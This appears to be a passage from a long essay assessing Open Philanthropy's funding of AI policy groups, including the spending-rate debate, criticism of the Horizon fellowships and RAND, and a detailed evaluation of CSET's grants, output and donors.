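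Phil Trammell, whose own work models when patient philanthropists should give, criticised it on more technical grounds. He thought the approach was broadly right for a donor who controls the whole budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, for example by giving less, so the problem becomes a game-theoretic one with different answers. Trammell allowed that treating AI safety as having one big donor might be accurate enough, and it was more accurate before 2023 than it is now. But he also found mistakes that he thought made the figures unreliable. One concerned a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend its remaining money quickly. The value of waiting for the alarm seemed to depend on whether money was counted in dollars or millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Cook replied that his main results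 assumed no spending after an alarm. He later called that part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed it.

Other readers suspected that such a large increase in spending could do damage, for instance by giving donors a reputation for extravagance, or that there were no more good projects to fund. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also treats all donors as one, but finds that the best spending rate never rises above 5% a year, even if AGI is near. It warns that its model is certainly wrong in places. The 5% ceiling does not show whether 3% was too little, but it shows how much the 35% figure depends on Cook and Corlouer's assumptions.

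One of those assumptions soon changed. They had counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism movement, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune three weeks after they published. If we apply their 15% share for AI to what was left, the starting sum falls from $4 billion or more to about $2.3 billion. Spending 4% to 6% of that a year would come to $92 million to $138 million, which is not far above the $80 million that Open Philanthropy alone spent in 2021. The loss also shows that donors who wait may lose their money before they use it, a risk left out when we assume a steady rate of growth.

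Changed expectations about AI, however, favor faster spending. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, potentially within a few years. If they are right, the top row of the table was the relevant one, and its rates would mean spending $575 million or more a year even from a smaller fortune. I trust only the direction of the model's result, which is that donors were probably spending somewhat too slowly on AI risk as a whole. The model doesn't show how much of the shortfall was in policy.

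### Early funding and waiting, in an invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a policy centre costs $10 million and needs three years to become useful. There is a 30% chance that a policy window opens, meaning a period when politicians are ready to act on AI. If one opens, the centre has a 70% chance of giving good advice, which produces 100 units of benefit, and a 30% chance of giving bad advice, which does 50 units of harm.

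A funder who pays at the start can expect 0.3 × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50) = 16.5 units, or 1.65 per $1 million.

Suppose another funder waits and pays only if the window opens and the advice is known to be good. That happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the expected cost is $2.1 million. Because the centre starts late, it captures only 40% of the value, so the funder can expect 0.21 × 100 × 0.4 = 8.4 units, or 4 for each $1 million.

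Early funding achieves almost twice as much in total, but waiting achieves more than twice as much per dollar. Which is better depends on whether money or good opportunities are scarce. A funder with $10 million and many similar opportunities should wait on all of them, because it could then cover nearly five and expect about 40 units of benefit, compared with 16.5 from funding one centre early. A funder with plenty of money and only one such opportunity should fund it at the start, because waiting would save most of the money but lose about half of the benefit.

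Paying early brings an extra 8.1 units for an extra $7.9 million, or about 1.03 units per additional $1 million. Under the *funding bar*, the funder should wait if it can do better than that elsewhere.

The calendar-time argument concerns the 40% figure, the share of the value that a late centre could catch. If that share were 79% or more, waiting would produce more total value as well as more per dollar. If it were less than 16.5%, early funding would produce more even per dollar. The example also favours the funder who waits, because it assumes that somebody knows by then that the advice is good. Without that knowledge, the funder would pay whenever the window opened and would expect 6.6 units for $3 million, or 2.2 per $1 million. In practice, the people best placed to know this might be the staff of a centre that already existed.

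An early centre also has three years to discover its mistakes. Suppose it catches half of its bad advice before giving it. If it says nothing in those cases, the chance of harm falls from 30% to 15%. If it gives good advice instead, the chance of good advice also rises from 70% to 85%.

| Decision | Expected units | Expected cost | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.4 | $2.1 million | 4.0 |
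| Fund early, no correction | 16.5 | $10 million | 1.65 |
| Fund early, half of mistakes caught, centre stays silent | 18.75 | $10 million | 1.88 |
| Fund early, half of mistakes caught and put right | 23.25 | $10 million | 2.33 |
| Fund early, all mistakes caught and put right | 30 | $10 million | 3.0 |

Early funding achieves much more if the centre corrects its mistakes, but even a centre that corrects every mistake achieves less per dollar than waiting, because 70% of the time the window never opens. Correction still affects the decision because it raises the return on the extra money. If the centre corrects half of its mistakes, the extra $7.9 million buys 14.85 units, or about 1.9 per $1 million instead of 1.03, so early funding can meet a considerably higher required return. A centre whose staff defend their first opinion whatever they learn loses this advantage, and its value depends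 heavily on their judgement. Without correction, waiting would achieve more in total, as well as per dollar, if the chance of good advice were below about 45%.

The likelihood of a window matters just as much. Waiting yields 4 units per $1 million however likely the window is, while the return on early funding rises with that likelihood and exceeds 4 units above about 73%. A funder deciding in 2018 had to use whatever probability was reasonable then. Setting it at 1 because a window did open in 2023 makes early funding look obviously right, but that relies on hindsight.

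According to Muehlhauser, good opportunities were scarcer than money. In the example, this scarcity favours paying early for any good centre he could find, unless the extra money would have done more good in another cause. Open Philanthropy had other causes to fund, including GiveWell's recommended charities, so its choice also depended on how it weighed an uncertain reduction in the risk from AI against preventing deaths now.

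## The objection that private money steered public policy

Some critics object that the grants had too much influence. They say one very rich couple paid for many of the people who advised Congress and the White House on AI, although nobody had elected the couple or agreed to be governed by their view of the risks. Other critics complained that Muehlhauser spent too slowly, and he himself feared that his grants might do harm or change very little.

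### What Politico reported in October 2023

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon made this objection in *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (October 2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them for a year or two. Lazzaro (2023) summarised Bordelon's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

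The fellows worked close to the centre of the debate. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into AI regulation with the help of three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who sat on the committee that had just unveiled plans for licensing AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

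All this was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. But many of Bordelon's sources called it a conflict of interest, as did Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports his complaint that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write the laws on AI.

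The money came from a foundation, not from AI companies, so Stretton's description is not quite accurate. But the foundation had close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company's first funding round in 2021, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that in early 2025 she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million by late that year, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict. So when Bordelon was writing, the main donor behind the fellowships still had a private stake in an AI company that Congress was deciding how to regulate.

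The list of placements shows that the fellows had access, but to show that they changed policy, someone would have to compare what these offices proposed with what they would have proposed with different staff or none.

The critics Bordelon quoted also feared that attention to extreme risks would displace work on present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, told him there was a push to make long-term risk the only thing anybody cared about. Fellows add staff hours to an office, so their work need not take time from other AI issues. But a senator can champion only a few bills, and Congress can pass fewer still, so one concern can crowd out another in legislation. Some Horizon fellows did work on present harms, including ways to audit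 AI tools for equity, though a few examples don't show how the rest spent their time.

### Who gains from a licence

Venkatasubramanian objected specifically to licensing, telling Bordelon that any rule limiting who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. Many of the costs of a licence, such as safety tests, lawyers and secure buildings, are similar for large and small firms. OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $1.3 billion a year in October 2023. If those costs came to $20 million a year, it would have paid about 1.5% of its revenue, while a rival with revenue of $40 million would have paid half.

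Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, wrote in reply that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden companies that already had vast resources and would help start-ups and independent researchers, because the rules would not cover their less dangerous systems.

The two men were talking about different competitors. A start-up that builds a product on a small model pays nothing under the rule that Levine described. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI must cross the threshold and pay the full cost before it earns a leader's revenue. The rule could therefore help thousands of small firms and still protect the leaders from the few rivals able to challenge them. The harm grows if the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, because more firms then cross it each year. No licensing law followed, so nobody can check either prediction.

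### RAND and the Biden executive order

In a December 2023 follow-up, Bordelon described how RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government, had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, had become RAND's chief executive in 2022.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, set out the evidence in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4 of Biden's executive order on AI. That section required a federal agency to develop safety standards and the developers of the most capable models to report on their training and safety tests. Cruz also wrote that all six recommendations in a RAND official's Senate testimony in September 2023 appeared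 in the order, which Biden signed six weeks later. RAND's spokesperson described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Days before the signing, however, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

This is better evidence of influence than a list of placements, because Matheny acknowledged the help, but it is weaker evidence about the grants made before 2023. Cruz counted $16 million from Open Philanthropy to RAND in 2023 alone, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gives a total of $25 million. The earlier money is connected to the order mainly through Matheny, who had run the institute that Open Philanthropy paid to create. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. It gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, but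 neither the foundation nor the couple owns any of OpenAI.

RAND's role closely resembles Ash Carter's in the Nunn-Lugar programme, so a critic who objects to the method should object to Nunn-Lugar too. The critic could fairly reply that Congress had to vote for Nunn-Lugar, whereas Biden could issue an order without a vote.

### The same network, attacked from the right

Bordelon's sources feared that Open Philanthropy's network would protect AI companies from strict rules, while Republicans mostly feared that it would impose them. In July 2024, Cruz wrote to four agencies to ask whether outside groups were paying the staff who carried out Biden's order (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). In his letter to the National Science Foundation, he accused large technology companies of using the personnel act to pursue an "anti-competitive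 agenda" and named Moskovitz (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Later that year, he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, which is British, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

Whatever one thinks of the order, Cruz was right that agencies do not have to report these temporary appointments to the government's central personnel office. As a result, the public cannot easily find out who is working where and who pays them.

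In 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reported on Horizon fellows' links to controls on exports of advanced chips to China. One fellow had supported the controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the reporter asked whether the fellow had helped with it. The example is weak evidence that outsiders captured the government, since many Republicans had their own reasons to want such controls.

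The reporting most relevant to the early grants is the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). It used government records to trace how Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy then funded almost entirely. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. According to the same records, however, Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the government bore the cost, unlike with the Horizon fellows. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The reporter cautioned that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his views.

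David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser, made a broader attack. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. By August 2026, according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, he was calling a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Venkatasubramanian had made the same objection to licensing, but he wanted Congress to deal with present harms, while Sacks wanted it to leave the companies alone.

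The charge then spread from one company to the effective altruism movement. Senior administration figures began attacking the movement in September 2026, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), and Sacks later called groups linked to it a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, traced the backers of that summer's calls to slow AI to donors including Coefficient Giving. Much of its evidence consists of shared employers, past donations and accounts on an effective altruism website. These links show that the people know one another, which is unsurprising in a field this small, but they are poor evidence of a coordinated plan.

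Sacks had interests of his own, since his venture firm had invested in an AI start-up serving government contractors while he advised the president, according to the Croatian news site tportal (*Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*). In May 2026 he and Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn 2026). Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, while Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for that year's class of fellows. The comparison does not excuse a funder's conflicts of interest, but it makes it hard to believe that Open Philanthropy was the main private influence on technology policy.

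### What the funder and its grantees replied

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon and had earlier worked at CSET, answered the charge of control in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning and that he had run the programme independently. Fellows and host offices chose each other and decided what the fellows would work on. Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He added that former employees of AI companies were sometimes among the companies' sharpest critics.

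He also argued that the government needed the help. At CSET he had met people who understood the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. Government offices had policy experience but lacked technical expertise, and few programmes brought the two together. He said fellowships were not a lasting solution, because the government needed this expertise on its own staff.

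Someone close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some of its fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and a few had published essays against heavy regulation. At the time of that report, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Muehlhauser pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grantees also often advocated policies nearly opposite to one another's.

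These replies are a good answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy gave orders, but a weaker answer to the concern that it influenced policy by selecting people. A donor who pays for a hundred people to enter government changes which ideas officials hear, even if he never speaks to any of them. A programme that looks for people who care about emerging technology will find more who worry about AI than a random sample of lawyers would contain. That does not make the programme improper, since every employer and university selects people too, but it means that Open Philanthropy influenced policy without directing anyone.

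The AI blogger Zvi gives a separate reply to the charge of regulatory capture in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He argues that companies using fear as a marketing strategy would encourage their staff to discuss the risk of catastrophe in public. Instead, he writes, they discourage it, so the most worried employees often resign before they speak. This is some evidence against Sacks's account of the companies, but a rule proposed in good faith could still suit the largest firms.

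### The cost of having one main donor

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) came to accept a practical version of the objection. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it argued that the source of money matters more in policy work than in delivering medical services, because lawmakers care who pays for advice. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. A policy group that takes nearly all its money from one foundation may therefore lose influence as its budget grows.

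Many of the funder's leading grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group limits its largest donor to a share *s* of its budget, and everyone else gives *X*, the largest donor can give at most *X* × *s*/(1 − *s*). Each dollar from others therefore allows one more dollar from the largest donor if the limit is one half, but only 33 cents if it is one quarter. A small outside gift can thus raise the group's budget by considerably more than the gift itself.

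The funder responded by advising other donors on their giving, mostly without pooling their money, and by October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individuals on AI safety. It sometimes matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. It estimated that the opportunities it could recommend to other donors were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants. The estimate appeared in an appeal to those donors, so I would not rely on the exact figure. Horizon had already found other backers by late 2023, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, though Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million that year.

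If CSET had refused in 2019 to take more than half its money from one donor, and had found no donors besides Open Philanthropy and Hewlett, its budget would have been about $2 million a year instead of $12 million. Open Philanthropy could have funded a small institute with a balanced list of donors or a large one that depended on it, but probably not a large independent one.

More donors may not solve the problem either. Leicht, in *The Flood*, warns that employees of AI companies will soon become rich when their firms go public, and that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to take their money. If the money arrives too narrowly and too visibly, he argues, it will raise suspicion and help mobilise opponents. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also ties the next wave of giving to two stock-market listings. Critics could then say that the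 money for AI policy came from AI companies' own shareholders, and that criticism would be closer to the truth than Stretton's was in 2023.

### Four questions behind the disagreement

Some people defend Open Philanthropy's caution, some wanted it to spend more, and some think it had too much influence. They disagree partly about values, but they also make different assumptions about what happened.

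Cruz and the Washington Examiner assume that the grants made a difference, and so do the funder's admirers, who cite many of the same people and policies. If the White House would have hired someone with Buchanan's views anyway, Open Philanthropy deserves less credit and less blame for the chip controls. Muehlhauser suspects that even the best work had only a very slight effect. If he is right, both critics and admirers overstate the grants' influence.

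A grant can change policy for the worse. People who think chip controls reduced the danger from AI will count Buchanan's appointment as a success, while people who think the controls worsened the rivalry with China will count it as a failure. Evidence that a fellow wrote part of a bill does not help settle that disagreement.

People who think the grants should have been larger have to show that there were people to hire and institutions to fund, which Muehlhauser doubted, and that more money from the same couple would not have made the recipients less credible. An extra $10 million for CSET might have bought more research, but Cruz might also have cited it in his letter.

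CSET, RAND and Horizon are famous because they reached people in power, and both admirers and critics have reason to cite them. Under hits-based giving, most grants are expected to achieve little, so three prominent successes could come from a good portfolio or a poor one. A fair estimate of what another $50 million would have done has to include the grants that nobody has written about.

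## What CSET produced for about $100 million

CSET got more money than any other AI policy group that Open Philanthropy backed before 2023. It is also easier to judge than most, because its results can be compared with the hopes and fears Open Philanthropy published when it made the first grant, in January 2019.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $55 million

Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund CSET for five years. The new think tank would give officials and journalists nonpartisan technical advice on new technologies and their effects on security, starting with AI.

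Open Philanthropy expected calls for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept advancing quickly. A big funding programme or a new regulation could greatly change AI's benefits and risks. The effects would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, but well-informed advisers would be useful whichever ones turned out to matter.

It also thought that American security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former navy secretary Richard Danzig that it had paid to publicise. Danzig argued that the best technology does not make a country safe, because it does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which appear only when the parts of a system interact. His example was the First World War. With AI, two countries might each build automated weapons for sensible reasons and then each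 have a reason to strike first, before the other destroyed its weapons. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded race for superiority would make such dangers much worse, and hoped that better advice would make officials take them seriously.

Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET rested on the founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. He had worked for many years in global health and shared Open Philanthropy's interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him in confidence, and concluded that they respected him. It thought nobody else combined these qualities to the same degree.

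His founding team was also senior. William Hannas had been the chief analyst of Chinese science at a CIA unit that studies public sources, Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Dewey Murdick had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, after a period studying Chinese AI in Beijing. Open Philanthropy called the grant "the best chance we can expect to see for some time" to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of.

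### What Open Philanthropy feared, and what happened

Open Philanthropy worried that the grant was premature, because people did not yet understand the benefits and risks of advanced AI well and might not be able to give useful advice about them. CSET was nearly four years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If it had spent the $55 million evenly, it would have spent about $43 million by then.

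Some of that early work was well timed. In May 2021 CSET published a study of how language models could write disinformation, and that October its researchers held a workshop on the subject with people from OpenAI and Stanford. When politicians suddenly wanted to understand these systems in early 2023, CSET's staff briefed officials in Congress and the executive branch. Murdick testified to a House committee that June and a Senate subcommittee in September.

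But arriving early does not guarantee good advice. In the same period, CSET told officials that advanced chips were vital to AI and that growth in the computing power used for AI was slowing. It later surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that skilled people were the main resource. These findings can all be true, but the first is a reason for officials to focus more on chips, and the other two are reasons to focus on them less. They suggest that Open Philanthropy was right about the difficulty of the task, though it worried more than it needed to about the timing.

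Open Philanthropy also worried, as Karnofsky had earlier, that CSET's work could lead to hasty regulation, but it trusted CSET to be careful. Congress passed no law to license AI, and the main federal intervention before 2023, the October 2022 controls on chip exports, regulated trade with China more than AI developers at home. By the time general regulation was under serious discussion, Muehlhauser himself favoured licences for the most capable models. In 2025, three CSET researchers argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, against a proposal to stop the states from regulating AI.

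Open Philanthropy's most specific reservation was about Matheny. It wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. In January 2021 it gave CSET another $8 million and still named him as the center's leader. In March he joined the Biden White House, where he held several senior posts until June 2022. Murdick replaced him, at first as interim director. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy committed another $38.92 million over three years, nearly five times the January award.

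The new grant came to about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million under the first, and the two overlapped by more than two years. Open Philanthropy didn't publish its reasons for renewing support, but it evidently thought CSET could do without Matheny. The renewal is some evidence that the first grant had gone well, because Open Philanthropy had seen CSET's work and was free to refuse. However, Muehlhauser had investigated the original grant and handled both 2021 awards, so he was judging a project he had chosen.

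### Why CSET announced $42 million

CSET described the August increase as $42 million, but Open Philanthropy recorded $38.92 million. CSET's figure probably includes a later grant of $3.33 million from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme to study biological research that people could misuse. The two grants total $42.25 million.

| Award | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | five years | to open CSET |
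| January 2021 | $8 million | not given | general support, especially for AI and security |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | three years | general support, especially for AI and security |
| After August 2021 | $3.33 million | three years | risks of biological research |
| **Total** | **$105.25 million** | | |

The Washington Examiner put the total for 2019 to 2021 at $97 million. That equals the original $55 million plus the $42 million CSET announced, so the reporter probably left out the $8 million award of January 2021.

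CSET said its funding from all sources would exceed $100 million between 2019 and 2025. Murdick valued how the money was given as much as the amount. He said it let researchers choose the most important topics without having to deliver something to a donor every few months.

### What the money paid for

By the time of that announcement, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. In its fifth-anniversary review, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff and more than 250 reports. Each report would have cost about $220,000 if CSET had spent only the original $55 million by then, or about $420,000 if it had spent all $105 million. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of a report, because the same money also paid for briefings, data and translation.

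CSET's translations and data tools may be among its most useful output. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 foreign documents, mostly Chinese, and put 192 of them online, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and its "Made in China 2025" industrial strategy. Its data team built free public tools, including a map of the world's scientific research, a guide to the semiconductor supply chain and a service called Scout that finds and summarises Chinese technology news. Other researchers and officials can use the translations and tools whether or not they agree with CSET's recommendations. A short policy grant would probably not have paid for them, since a database has to be kept up to date for years.

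CSET also made grants. Toner led its *Foundational Research Grants* programme, which pays outside technical teams to study questions with long-term consequences for national security. In one round, CSET's *Call for research ideas* offered up to $750,000 a project for ways to assure that general-purpose AI systems behave as intended in unpredictable settings. The goal Open Philanthropy had come to trust most was strong evidence that AI systems are safe, so in this round CSET was pursuing its funder's preferred aim as well as giving advice.

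Several of CSET's published totals are less impressive when broken down. It reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but these included over 300 media interviews and quotations. The rest were more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies, which is still a lot for an institute of its size. Its 100 or more "data-rich analyses" that year included over 50 blog posts and commentaries. For the following year, CSET (2024) reported 93 publications and 200 briefings, so the number of briefings apparently fell by about a third, unless CSET changed how it counted them.

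### Whether officials decided differently

A briefing shows that an official was willing to listen, and a citation shows that someone found a report useful enough to mention, but neither shows that CSET changed a decision. CSET mostly doesn't claim to have done so in its own accounts of its influence.

| CSET's work | What followed | How CSET describes the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Report on American investment in Chinese AI companies, February 2023 | Biden's executive order on such investment | the order "reflected some of the same policies" |
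| Research on immigration and AI talent | First report of the National AI Advisory Committee, May 2023 | the committee cited CSET heavily and highlighted its recommendations |
| Study of prize competitions | White House research plan for AI, 2023 update | the plan "directly referenced" the study |
| Research on AI education | A bill to pay for AI literacy training | the research "informed" the bill |
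| Study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military AI contracts, 2025 | Congressional scrutiny of chip exports | the study "informed" the scrutiny |

It is hard to tell how much CSET influenced the executive order on investment. CSET identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and called for better data on the money, and people in Congress and the executive branch read its report. But by its own account, CSET published the report when the debate over restricting such investment was at its height. It therefore did not start the debate, and officials who were already considering restrictions could have arrived at similar ones without it. Most likely, the report gave officials better facts and they wrote a somewhat better order, which is worth something but much less than causing the order.

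The references to CSET's work by the advisory committee and in the White House research plan are stronger evidence that the work was used, because anyone can look them up. They are still weak evidence that it changed a decision, since committees often cite research that supports what they already believe.

Some of the citations are weaker evidence of CSET's influence because they came from bodies with ties to Matheny. In 2021 CSET listed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, of which Matheny was a member, and the White House, where he was by then working, among the bodies that had cited its work. These ties don't make the citations improper, and other citations came from bodies without such an obvious link, including the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

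All these claims of influence come from CSET itself, which needs donors and so has reason to present itself well. Open Philanthropy did not publish an assessment of the first grant's results when it announced the later ones. Senator Cruz's staff and the Washington Examiner wrote the most probing outside accounts, but they disliked the network's influence, so they looked for connections rather than good advice. A useful evaluation would ask the officials CSET briefed what was in their drafts before and after the briefings, then compare them with officials who worked on the same subject and had never met CSET's staff.

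Even such a study might find no effect from a worthwhile grant. At Open Philanthropy's traditional bar of 100x, grants of $105 million should produce benefits worth about $10.5 billion. If an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a figure invented for this example, CSET would meet that bar by making the catastrophe about 0.1 percentage points less likely. At the 1,000x that Muehlhauser mentioned in 2021, it would have to reduce the chance by about one percentage point. Nobody can observe a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe. CSET could therefore have been an excellent grant without anyone being able to prove it, but a think tank that achieved nothing could be defended in the same way, so this argument does not count in CSET's favour.

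### Advice about winning

Open Philanthropy wanted to correct officials' fixation on technological superiority, but CSET has spent much of its effort on questions that officials with that fixation would ask. Of its five main lines of research in 2023, one, called Assessment, dealt mainly with AI failures and accidents. The others covered military and government uses of AI, American competitiveness, the workforce, and the methods other countries use to acquire technology. CSET called its first spring symposium, in April 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

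This was partly intended, since CSET's goals from the start included studying technology in countries that interested American policymakers. Security officials are also more likely to trust advisers who can answer their questions about China. Accurate information can also calm a rivalry, because a government that knows what its rival is buying is less likely to imagine something worse. CSET has worked on more direct dangers too. It held a workshop with Google DeepMind in July 2023 on the risks of the most advanced AI systems, and another in 2025 on AI systems that do AI research, a subject it thought Washington was neglecting.

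But a study of Chinese military purchases may also persuade Congress to race harder against China. Most of the policy effects CSET reports concern chips, investment and the workforce, and it has offered much less evidence that officials became more worried about accidents or arms races. In 2019 Open Philanthropy listed the risk that CSET would bring on regulation too early, but not the risk that it would strengthen the competitive attitude it was meant to moderate, which now looks more serious. Security officials clearly listen to CSET, but its record doesn't show whether they also became more cautious.

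### Where the staff went

One of CSET's original goals was to prepare people for important policy jobs. The evidence on this goal is better because anyone can check who holds a job. By 2021, former staff were working in Congress and at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Stanford, and some current staff were on fellowships in government. CSET's announcement did not name them or say how many there were.

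The most prominent former CSET staff are Matheny, who went on to run RAND, and Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity before Matheny brought him to the White House. Zwetsloot, the co-founder of Horizon, also worked at CSET. Through its former staff, CSET therefore contributed to RAND and Horizon, which Open Philanthropy funded separately.

However, the most famous careers are weak evidence that CSET made a difference. Matheny had already been a senior intelligence official, and Buchanan was a Georgetown professor with a book on cybersecurity from Oxford University Press. The Biden administration might well have hired both men if CSET had never existed. CSET more plausibly gave them two years of concentrated work on AI policy, and gave Buchanan a director who knew his work and could soon offer him a White House job. CSET probably made more difference to its lesser-known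 junior analysts, who would otherwise have had far fewer chances to work full time on AI policy in 2019 or 2020.

People also join CSET from government and industry. CSET set up an advisory board in October 2025, whose members include Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce, and Joel Meyer, who runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Such members help an institute understand government and industry, but they also bring their employers' interests closer to its research.

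### After the founding money

CSET knew it depended too heavily on one donor. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had given it more than $100 million. Only three other donors, the Musk, Hewlett and NobleReach Foundations, had given $1 million or more, and none had given more than $6 million. CSET reports its gifts in ranges, which add up to an Open Philanthropy share of between about 82% and 96% of the total. In his letter for 2023, Murdick promised to diversify the funding the following year.

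The replacement grants have been much smaller. The Hewlett Foundation, which had given $2 million over two years in 2019, gave $300,000 over two years in December 2023 and added $275,000 for one year in October 2024. Some of the new money was also for a specific subject. The Rockefeller Foundation, for instance, gave $250,000 for work on how the federal government could use generative AI to improve citizens' lives. That research may be worthwhile, but Murdick had praised a different arrangement in 2021.

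The donors that CSET (2026) thanked for gifts in 2025 did not include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave at least $1 million. Apple, the defence contractor Leidos and the chip company Nvidia gave smaller amounts, and Danzig, whose report had shaped the original grant, gave between $1,000 and $14,999. The gifts total at least $2.4 million, and possibly much more, because CSET did not give exact amounts for the two largest. CSET's *Funding Policy* also lists Microsoft, the data company Scale AI and an AI safety fund run by an industry body as past donors.

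CSET's newer donors change the objection that one rich couple paid for its advice. CSET now studies chip controls while taking a small gift from Nvidia, whose sales the controls restrict, and it studies AI regulation while taking one of its largest gifts from Google's charity. Several donors with different interests may be safer than one, but the new donors have a more direct commercial interest in CSET's recommendations than Good Ventures had in 2019.

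CSET's resident staff had also fallen from 63 to about 49 by July 2026, when its *Our Team* page listed 56 people, including seven non-resident fellows or affiliates. Even at $150,000 each, 49 people would cost more than $7 million a year. Either the largest gifts in 2025 were well above $1 million, or CSET was still spending earlier grants or had other income. Of the eight founding leaders Open Philanthropy named in 2019, only Toner, Hannas and Sulmeyer were still listed, Sulmeyer as an affiliate.

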